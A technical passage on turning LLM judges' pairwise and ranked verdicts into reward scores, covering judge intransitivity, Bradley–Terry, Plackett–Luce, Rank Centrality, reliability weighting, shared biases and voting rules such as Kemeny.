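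Yu and colleagues also trained small judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing the verdicts that conflicted with a consistent order, about 20% of the data, lowered the small judges' intransitivity rate from 64.3% to 50.5%. In a separate comparison, removing a random 20% made almost no difference. The judges' agreement with human labels rose slightly after the conflicting verdicts were removed, from 66.5% to 67.1%, although it should have fallen if those verdicts had carried much real information. This mildly supports treating the conflicts as noise, but it also shows that a judge can become much more consistent with hardly any gain in accuracy.

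### One noisy order or several consistent ones

Liu and colleagues, who treat cycles mainly as random error, argue that cycles can be used to identify which verdicts are wrong. If a judge mistakenly prefers the worst of eight responses to the best, each of the six responses in between can complete a cycle, because the judge correctly places it below the best and above the worst. A correct verdict is part of a cycle only if some other verdict is wrong, so a verdict that belongs to many cycles is probably an error.

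In Liu and colleagues' simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that their method discarded were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulated errors were independent and equally likely on every pair. The simulations therefore support the method if real cycles come from this kind of noise, but they don't test whether real cycles do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real noise varies between prompts and pairs, and that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles.

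*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests the assumption that a model's preferences follow a single order with some noise. Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt.

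Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$'s win rate against $k$ is at least the larger of those two win rates. This holds whenever each item has one score and the same kind of independent noise affects every item. The score gap between $i$ and $k$ is then at least as large as the gap between $i$ and $j$ or between $j$ and $k$, and a larger gap never lowers the win rate. In the example, A beats B in 67% of the rankings and B beats C in 78%, so A should beat C in at least 78%. A beats C in only 44%, a shortfall of 33 percentage points.

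Some shortfall will arise by chance even if the condition holds. Chawla and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024):

1. Order the items by their average win rate, and compute the average shortfall over all triplets.
2. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' averages and never falls as the gap grows.
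3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from that curve, with the same number of comparisons as the real one.
4. Reject the single noisy order if the real shortfall exceeds nearly all the simulated ones.

The test rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy order for nearly all combinations of model and item set. The result held in separate analyses of each wording and presentation order. But the size of the effect varied widely. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With many comparisons, a departure too small to matter for a reward can still be statistically significant.

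Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several orders, each consistent, and draws on one of them at each comparison. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model gives order $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ and its own scores $s_{ik}$. It also allows for a probability $\alpha_k$ that the model simply guesses:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_{ik}-s_{jk})}}\right]$$

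If a judge picked one of the example's three orders at random, with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, and followed it without error, its average results would exactly match the example's win matrix.

The fitted mixtures often used several orders. The effective number of orders, which counts an order with a small weight as a fraction of one, reached 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. To check whether the extra orders were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single set of scores did. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and cities.

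### What the rejection of a single order establishes

The mixture explanation doesn't fit all of the study's own results. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture consisted of only one order. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mix of orders may have caused that violation.

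Unequal noise is one possible cause of violations of strong stochastic transitivity, even when the responses have a single true order. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. A is a long, unusual response, and the judge's impression of it varies with a standard deviation of 2. B and C are plain, and the standard deviation for each is only 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C 83% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, so the condition fails.

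Unequal noise of this kind can't produce a lasting majority cycle, because the response with the higher score still wins more than half the time. A better test is a weaker condition, weak stochastic transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines it as requiring only that if $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ beats $k$ at least half the time. This is the weakest condition under which some overall ranking fits all the majorities. If it fails after many repeats in both presentation orders, independent noise around one ranking is no longer a good explanation, whether or not the noise is equal.

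A stable cycle might still come from an error. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its fitted orders and 41st in the one with the largest weight. Denver is the 19th largest US city. City populations have one correct order, so the differences between the fitted orders reflect factual error. If an AI judge makes a similar error about a claim in one response, its verdicts can form a stable cycle that should be trusted no more than random error.

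The study also compared separate jokes, cities, isotopes and people, whereas responses to one training prompt share a topic and often much of their wording. Responses from the same policy may be closer in quality, which makes chance cycles more likely, but they may also differ in fewer ways, which makes cycles from conflicting standards less likely. Chawla and colleagues add that they did not separate correlated noise from multiple orders, and that they have no evidence outside the comparisons to confirm the orders they found.

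Conflicting standards can also produce a cycle without any switching between orders. Yu and colleagues give an example with three responses judged on rigor, vividness and richness:

| | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

If the judge picks whichever response wins on two of the three standards, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a separate win probability for each standard, in which the majority decides. Suppose that on each standard, a response has an 80% chance of beating the one ranked just below it and a 94% chance of beating the one two places below. Each response in the cycle then beats the next 66% of the time, so more calls to the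 judge would make the cycle clearer.

A developer can test whether conflicting standards cause the cycles by asking the judge to apply one standard at a time. If the cycles disappear under each standard but return when the judge weighs the standards together, conflict between them is the likely cause. If cycles are just as common under a single standard, noise or bias is more likely.

Whole rankings also contain evidence that the win matrix discards. If a judge has one underlying order, A, B, C, and makes occasional random errors, it should most often swap neighbors, giving B, A, C or A, C, B. Neither ranking occurs in the example, where all five rankings that differ from A, B, C move one response past both of the others. That pattern fits three standards better than random errors around one order, but nine rankings from correlated calls are too few to be conclusive.

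### Measuring how cyclic a group is

A count does not show whether a cycle is trivial or severe. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) counts the triplets that form a cycle, an old measure of judges' reliability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the fewest preferences that would have to change to produce a consistent order, with ties allowed. Both measures equal 1 for the example, and would still equal 1 if every majority in the cycle were 9–0.

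The Hodge decomposition takes the size of each majority into account. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced it to ranking as a way to split win margins into a part that scores can explain and a part that they cannot. When the judge has compared every pair equally often, the calculation is short. Let $m_{ij}$ be the wins of $i$ over $j$ minus its losses, and let each response's score be the sum of its margins divided by the number of responses, $n$:

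$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

The difference $s_i - s_j$ is the score part of the margin, and the remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. Among A, B and C alone, the scores are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3:

| Pair | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B over C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 35 | 8 | 27 |

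The scores rate responses A and B equal and C lower. They leave out the cyclic part of the judge's preferences, which accounts for 27/35, or 77%, of the squared margins.

Adding D, which loses to each of the others by 9, raises the total of the squared margins to 278. Scores fit D's losses well, so the cyclic part is only 29, or about 10%, even though the judge's verdicts on A, B and C haven't changed. A developer who saw only the 10% might conclude that the group has a clear order, yet the cycle involves the three responses that compete for the highest reward. The sum of the margins around a loop avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the other responses in the group. For A, B and C, it is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 with or without D.

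*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* also observes, more generally, that when inconsistencies are mostly confined to small loops, the order of responses far apart in the ranking is reliable, but the order of close ones isn't. In the example, the developer can trust that D is worst but not that A is better than C.

Neither the loop sum nor the cyclic share shows what caused a cycle. If the counts among A, B and C had come from 27 independent pairwise comparisons, chance would give the loop sum a standard deviation of up to 5.2, so a sum of 9 could then be only 1.7 standard deviations from zero. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the cyclic part as mostly noise and outliers, but first separates out position bias. If A wins by a margin of 0.6 when listed first, and B wins by 0.2 when listed first, the advantage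 of coming first is the average of the two, 0.4, and A's margin without it is 0.2.

The cyclic part can be nonzero even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. All three margins are 0.4, but scores that fit the first two exactly would predict 0.8 for the third. The decomposition therefore assigns 11% of the squared margins to the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues apply it to log-odds instead, where a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model has no cyclic part. But a 9–0 result has infinite log-odds, so a developer has to pull such results toward an even split first.

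After a partial schedule, a developer also has to check loops of more than three competitors, because a cycle may run through pairs that form no triangle. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives an example with four competitors in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and no other pairs are compared. Checking only triplets would miss this cycle.

When some pairs are compared more often than others, a cycle can produce an apparent winner. Spearing and colleagues consider three players, one who always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. If every pair meets equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry model rates the players equal and predicts a 50% chance for every match, although each result is certain. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first. Similarly, if a group of responses formed a cycle, the response compared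 most often with one it beats would get a higher reward.

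## Fitting scores with the Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The oldest way to turn disagreeing rankings into scores assumes that each response has a true score and that the judge ranks responses by their true scores plus random noise. The shape of the noise distribution determines the model. In the running example, changing only that distribution changes whether A or B gets the highest reward.

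### Three models from one idea

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used this idea to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens many times does not always pick the same one, so Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value. Let $s_i$ be that value and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the fluctuation, and let $r$ be the correlation between the fluctuations of the two specimens. If the noise is Gaussian, then

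$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone pointed out that if every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observations. The simplest version, Case V, sets all the $\sigma_i$ equal and $r$ to zero.

Gumbel noise gives the other two models, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce. The Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail, so a judge with Gumbel noise greatly overrates a response more often than it greatly underrates one. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that $i$ beats $j$. For pairs, Gumbel noise gives almost the same probabilities as Gaussian noise.

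For whole rankings, it is easier to work with strengths, $\theta_i = e^{s_i}$. If $u_i$ is the perceived quality of response $i$ under Gumbel noise, then $e^{-u_i}$ behaves like a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and rate $\theta_i$. The ranking is then the finishing order of a race. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so once the first runner has finished, the others' remaining times have the same distribution as at the start. Ranking the group therefore amounts to choosing the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model:

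$$P(i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\theta_{i_k}}{\theta_{i_k} + \theta_{i_{k+1}} + \cdots + \theta_{i_n}}$$

If A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the order A, B, C has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3.

*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) traces the Plackett–Luce model to Luce's axiom of choice, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. Near-copies violate this axiom, and a policy often writes several similar responses to the same prompt. Suppose a judge finds X and Y equally good, and the policy then writes a second response almost identical to Y. Under the axiom, X's chance of coming first falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but a judge that sees the two copies as the same response will still put X first about half the time. Plackett–Luce cannot represent this. Thurstone's model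 can, because it allows the judge's errors to be correlated, and a judge that overrates one copy will overrate the other.

### Bradley–Terry uses only total wins

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a developer looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, $W_i$ the total wins of $i$, and $N_{ij}$ the number of times the judge compared the two. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood is

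$$\ell = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j} = \sum_i W_i \ln\theta_i - \sum_{i<j} N_{ij}\ln(\theta_i+\theta_j)$$

(Developers train neural reward models with the same loss, but a network computes the scores from the text.) The right-hand side contains each response's total wins but not which responses it beat. At the maximum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the judge has compared all pairs equally often, a response with more wins always gets a higher score.

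Leaving D aside for now, A has 6 + 4 = 10 wins, B has 3 + 7 = 10 and C has 5 + 2 = 7. A and B therefore get equal scores. To match C's total, the fitted model must expect each of them to beat C in 5.5 of 9 comparisons, which puts their scores $\ln(5.5/3.5)$, or 0.45, above C's.

The fitted scores predict that A beats B 50% of the time, B beats C 61% and A beats C 61%, but the observed rates are 67%, 78% and 44%. Each prediction is off by 17 percentage points because scores cannot reproduce the cyclic part of the margins. The tie between A and B does not depend on the cycle. If A had beaten both B and C by 5–4, and B had beaten C 6–3, there would be no cycle and A would be the Condorcet winner, but the win totals would still be 10, 10 and 7, so A and B would still tie.

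On balanced data, total wins already determine the order, so the model adds only the spacing between scores. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals for experiments at a neutron source. They ranked the proposals by Bradley–Terry score, but counting wins would have given the same ranking.

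### Computing the scores

The likelihood equations have no general closed-form solution, but a simple iteration solves them. Start with any positive strengths and repeatedly replace each one with

$$\theta_i' = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}/(\theta_i+\theta_j)}$$

then rescale them to sum to 1. Ernst Zermelo published this method in 1929. In 2000, Lange, Hunter and Yang showed that it belongs to a general class called minorization–maximization, or MM, and Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, extended the approach to generalizations of the model, including Plackett–Luce. Each step of Zermelo's method replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere, then moves to that function's maximum. The likelihood therefore never falls. In the example, starting from equal strengths, the first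 update gives A and B 10/27 each and C 7/27, a gap of 0.36 in score. The next two updates raise the gap to 0.43 and 0.45.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into a faster iteration:

$$\theta_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j/(\theta_i+\theta_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\theta_i+\theta_j)}$$

On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's method needed an average of 12 iterations, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to comparisons of more than two items and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times. Speed hardly matters for a group of 4 or 16 responses, where the standard Newton method is usually fastest. Newman's and Zermelo's methods differ most when one response wins every comparison. The estimated strength of that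 response is infinite, and Newman's method reaches this value in one step, while Zermelo's only approaches it.

### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) computes scores from a random walk among the responses instead of maximizing a likelihood. At each step, the walk picks one of the current response's opponents at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise it stays where it is. When the schedule skips some pairs, the walk has a correspondingly higher chance of staying at responses with fewer opponents. A response's strength is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

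If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, this recovers the right strengths. The walker moves from $i$ to $j$ at a rate proportional to $\theta_j/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$. If the time spent at each response is proportional to its strength, the flow from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to $\theta_i\theta_j/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$, which equals the flow from $j$ to $i$.

In the example, the model does not hold, and the walker spends 39.4% of the time at A, 36.2% at B and 24.5% at C. A ranks above B, although both have 10 wins, because six of A's wins were over B, whereas seven of B's were over C. A win over a strong response counts for more because the walker visits strong responses more often and so has more chances to move from them to the responses that beat them.

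Negahban and colleagues proved that Rank Centrality needs close to the theoretical minimum number of comparisons when pairs are chosen at random. For other schedules, the error depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses. Scores are less reliable, for example, when a group is split into two halves with few comparisons between them. In their simulations with 400 items and only some of the pairs compared, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Scoring each item by the fraction of its comparisons it won left an error that repeating the comparisons could not remove, because some items had faced easier opponents.

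### Plackett–Luce puts B first

Plackett–Luce uses the whole rankings, and among A, B and C the judge returned A, B, C four times, B, C, A three times and C, A, B twice. Multiplying the probabilities of all nine gives

$$L = \frac{\theta_A^6\,\theta_B^7\,\theta_C^5}{(\theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_C)^9\,(\theta_B+\theta_C)^4\,(\theta_A+\theta_C)^3\,(\theta_A+\theta_B)^2}$$

Each exponent in the numerator is the number of rankings in which that response did not come last. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov et al., 2026) describes a fitting method that uses the same count. An MM iteration finds the maximum at strengths of 0.39 for B, 0.36 for A and 0.25 for C.

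B comes first, although A has four first places to B's three. Each ranking consists of two choices, one among all three responses and one between the remaining two. The judge chose A in 6 of the 14 choices where it was available (43%) and B in 7 of 15 (47%). B also did better after allowing for two-way choices being easier to win. If the three responses were equally good, A would be expected to win 5.5 of its choices and B 6, so A exceeded its expected number by 0.5 and B by 1.

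Last places matter so much because Gumbel noise has a long upper tail. One large overestimate can put a mediocre response first, but a good response rarely drops to last. B was last of the three only twice, while A was last three times.

Now suppose that the judge's large errors are underestimates, perhaps because it occasionally misreads a good response. The noise is then a Gumbel distribution turned upside down, and the judge in effect picks the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. Fitting that model to the same nine rankings puts A first:

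| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Plackett–Luce, best chosen first | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Plackett–Luce, worst chosen first | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Pairwise comparisons cannot show which way the noise is skewed, because the difference between two errors drawn independently from the same skewed distribution is symmetric. Whole rankings can show this, but nine are too few. Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce also performed almost equally when Grishina and colleagues used them to rank 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 data sets. The average Kendall tau correlation between the overall ranking and the rankings on single data sets was 0.567 for Bradley–Terry and 0.558 for Plackett–Luce.

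A model that puts items in the right order can still give inaccurate probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that popular ranking models, including Plackett–Luce, often give poorly calibrated probabilities when there are many items to rank.

### A ranking is worth less than its pairs

Many developers break rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry scores as if the judge had compared each pair separately. If Plackett–Luce is the true model, this shortcut finds the right scores given enough rankings, because Plackett–Luce gives $i$ the same chance of ranking above $j$ as Bradley–Terry does. But the pairs in one ranking are not independent, because if noise lifts A to the top, A beats every other response.

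When $n$ responses are equally good and the judge compares every pair separately, the difference between two responses' total wins has a variance of $n/2$. If the judge instead ranks the whole group, the variance is $n(n+1)/6$, which is larger by a factor of $(n+1)/3$. For eight responses, the factor is 3, so the 28 pairs in one ranking provide only about as much evidence as 9 separate comparisons. For 16 responses, the 120 pairs provide about as much evidence as 21 separate comparisons.

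The shortcut therefore understates the uncertainty. In the example, it gives the 0.45 gap between A and C a standard error of about 0.54. The standard error should be about 0.63 if the nine rankings are independent, and higher if the calls are correlated. Both standard errors are larger than the gap.

Turner and colleagues describe an alternative, Mallows' Bradley–Terry model, which is different from the distance-based Mallows model. Like the shortcut, it multiplies the pairwise probabilities, but it then divides by the total of these products over all possible rankings, so cyclic results get no probability. A and B still tie under this model, but the gap to C shrinks from 0.45 to 0.34 because, without cycles, the same score gap produces more lopsided rankings.

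### A response that never wins

D lost all 27 of its comparisons. Lowering D's score always makes those losses more probable, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. Plackett–Luce and Rank Centrality have the same problem, as both give D a strength of zero. The scores of A, B and C relative to one another don't change.

Hunter gives a general condition, due to Lester Ford, for Bradley–Terry scores to be finite. However you split the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. With nine rankings and a clearly bad response, this condition is likely to fail often, because the bad response may never win.

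The usual remedy is a prior, which pulls the scores toward each other. Newman starts from the assumption that, before any comparisons, a response's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving every response one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an opponent with a score of 0. Turner and colleagues' software adds half a win and half a loss by default. A developer can choose any amount, and the choice determines how far D falls:

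| Fictitious wins and losses per response | Score of A and B | Score of C | Score of D | Gap between A and C, divided by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.34 | −2.79 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | −4.94 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −7.23 | 0.13 |

Each tenfold weakening of the prior lowers D's score by a little over 2, and nothing in the rankings favors one row over another. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, D's extreme score increases that divisor and so shrinks the training signal between A and C. The last column shows that this signal is half as large with the weakest prior as with the strongest. The prior should therefore be chosen deliberately and kept the same for every prompt.

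Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) proved in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* that MM can also become arbitrarily slow as the prior weakens. For Rank Centrality, Negahban and colleagues suggest adding one fictitious win in each direction to every pair the judge has compared.

### Uneven schedules change the winner

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, comparing one pair more often just makes the scores more precise. If the model is wrong, it can change the order, as it did for rock, paper and scissors. Suppose the judge compares one pair 27 times and the other two pairs 9 times each, with exactly the same win rates as in the example. Setting C's score to 0, the fits are:

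| Pair compared 27 times | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0 |
| C and A | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0 |

No set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fit comes closest to the rate with the most data. Extra comparisons of A and B rank A first, and extra comparisons of either other pair rank B first. A Swiss-style schedule that skips some pairs has a similar effect, because the scores only have to match the results for the pairs it includes.

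If the judge has compared every pair at least once, a developer can avoid this by fitting win rates instead of counts, which gives each pair equal weight. But a rate based on one comparison then counts as much as a rate based on 27. Rank Centrality already uses rates, so it would return the same strengths in all four rows. Neither method can make up for pairs that the judge never compared.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

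So far, all nine rankings have counted equally. If they came from several judges, a developer may want to give better judges more weight without knowing in advance which ones they are. Two models from 2026 estimate the weights and the scores together:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the reliability of judge $k$. A judge with a large $\gamma_k$ nearly always prefers the response with the higher score, while one with $\gamma_k$ near zero picks almost at random. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits this model to verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fits it mainly to judges' probabilities and calls it BT-sigma, with $\sigma_k = 1/\gamma_k$. Unlike the mixture models that Chawla and colleagues used, both papers assume that all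 judges share one set of scores and differ only in reliability.

The results determine only the products $\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)$. Doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves these products unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by making the average of $\ln\gamma_k$ zero. With a single judge, $\gamma$ carries no information. One group of four responses contains too few comparisons to estimate nine reliabilities, so the developer would need to hold each judge's $\gamma_k$ constant across many prompts.

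Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight small open models as judges. They measured Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 means the same order. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, averaging each summary's win probabilities reached 45.2, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to all the judges' probabilities reached 49.4, and BT-sigma reached 50.5. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses, the figures were 54.6, 58.5 and 59.8. Most of the gain came from fitting scores, and the reliability weights added about one point. On SummEval, an ordinary fit to the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4, so pooling all eight judges equally did worse than using that judge alone. The reliability weights made up this loss without any human labels, but the full panel still scored only 0.1 points higher than Gemma-2-9B.

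In the same experiments, however, fitting to bare verdicts worked as well as fitting to probabilities, or better, for most of the individual judges. With Qwen2.5-7B judging the coherence of summaries, verdicts gave 51.4 and probabilities 44.8. Qian and colleagues attribute this to probabilities that contradict one another. Judges with more cycles generally gained more from switching to verdicts, with one clear exception.

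Xu, Tan and colleagues applied their model to rankings of chatbots. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, the weighted scores correlated at 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for unweighted scores. The weighted fit moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its score of 0.728 was only slightly above Claude-v1's 0.725, and the confidence intervals were more than 0.4 wide.

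The paper also reports that weighting narrowed the average interval on these data by 5.4%. That comparison is misleading because the two fits use different scales. The weighted scores ranged over 1.31 and the unweighted ones over 1.93, so the weighted intervals were wider relative to the differences between scores. The simulations provide better evidence. When judges differed in reliability, the unweighted model's 95% intervals contained the true score less often as data accumulated, because they shrank around a biased estimate. The judge-aware model's intervals still contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

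### Biases that every judge shares

In these models, a judge's reliability is its consistency with the fitted scores, which may not match its accuracy. On SummEval, BT-sigma's reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with how well the judges avoided cycles, but only at 0.72 with how well they agreed with people. A judge that always preferred the longer response, even when it was worse, would never produce a cycle.

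If all judges share such a preference, we cannot detect it from their rankings. Suppose every judge adds the same bonus $b_i$ to response $i$ for its length. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ then depends on $\gamma_k\left[(s_i+b_i)-(s_j+b_j)\right]$. The likelihood contains only the sums $s_i+b_i$, so every way of dividing a sum into quality and bonus fits equally well. For example, suppose a concise response has a true score of 1 and no bonus, while a padded one has a true score of 0 and a bonus of 2. With $\gamma_k = 1$, the padded response wins 73% of the time. Unbiased judges would produce the same results if the padded response's true score were 2.

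Reliability weights can make this worse. If eight judges have the bias and a ninth does not, the ninth contradicts the consensus by preferring the concise response 73% of the time. On pairs like this one, the best-fitting $\gamma$ for the ninth judge is close to zero, so the only judge without the bias has almost no effect on the scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement does not mean an aggregation method has removed shared biases.

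Position bias is different, because a developer can vary the order while the responses stay the same. Hunter describes a version of the model for the home advantage in sports, which works equally well for the response listed first:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ listed first}) = \frac{h\,\theta_i}{h\,\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

If the judge sees pairs in both orders, the fit can separate $h$ from the strengths. A developer needs evidence from outside the rankings to measure a preference for length, such as pairs with trusted answers or copies of a response that differ only in padding.

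## Finding a consensus order with Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Mallows

In the score models, whether A or B should get the highest reward depends on the shape of the judge's noise. Voting rules combine the rankings without estimating that shape. But the best-known rules also give different results on the nine rankings, and some of these rules imply a noise model of their own.

### Three rules on the nine rankings

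A response's Borda count is the number of times it ranks above another response, summed over all rankings. In a group of four, a response earns 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second place, 1 for each third place and none for a last place. The counts are the row sums of the win matrix: 19 for A, 19 for B, 16 for C and 0 for D. With complete rankings, Bradley–Terry scores put the responses in the same order.

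The Copeland score is the number of opponents that a response beats by majority, minus the number it loses to. A beats B and D and loses to C, so it scores 1. B and C also have two wins and one loss, so they score 1 too. D loses to all three and scores −3. A, B and C tie because Copeland ignores the size of each majority, so C's 5–4 win over A counts as much as B's 7–2 win over C.

The Kemeny ranking, the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the observed rankings, is also the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes. D goes last because no ranking puts it above anything. That leaves six possible orders of A, B and C, and 27 votes on their three pairs:

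| Order | Votes on A and B | Votes on B and C | Votes on A and C | Total in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, D. It overrides only one majority, C's 5–4 win over A, which is also the narrowest.

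All three rules can produce a different winner when the policy writes a near-copy of a response. Suppose it had written a second version of C, and the judge always ranked the two versions next to each other, with each ahead half of the time. The judge's comparisons of A and B stay the same. A would gain 4 wins and B would gain 7, so the Borda counts would become 23 for A and 26 for B. Copeland would also put B first, because B would beat three opponents and A would lose to two. The Kemeny ranking would still start with A, by 28 votes to 27, but with four versions of C it would start with B.

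### The noise model behind the Kemeny ranking

The Mallows model assumes that there is a true order, $\sigma_0$, and that a ranking becomes less likely the further it lies from that order. If $d$ is the Kendall tau distance, the probability of a ranking $\sigma$ is

$$P(\sigma \mid \sigma_0) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma_0)}}{Z(\varphi)}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

where $Z(\varphi)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The dispersion parameter $\varphi$ measures how noisy the judge is. Near 0, almost every ranking matches the true order, and near 1, all rankings are about equally likely.

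*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes a procedure that generates Mallows rankings. The judge compares every pair and gets each comparison right with a fixed probability $p$, as in Condorcet's model. If the verdicts contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again. The dispersion of the resulting rankings is $\varphi = (1-p)/p$.

The most probable true order is the one that maximizes the product of the probabilities of all nine rankings. This product is $\varphi$ raised to the total distance, divided by $Z(\varphi)^9$. The divisor is the same for every candidate order, and $\varphi$ is below 1, so the product is largest when the total distance is smallest. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three candidates in the 18th century. Conitzer and Sandholm recount that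 Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later and showed that the solution was the rule John Kemeny had proposed.

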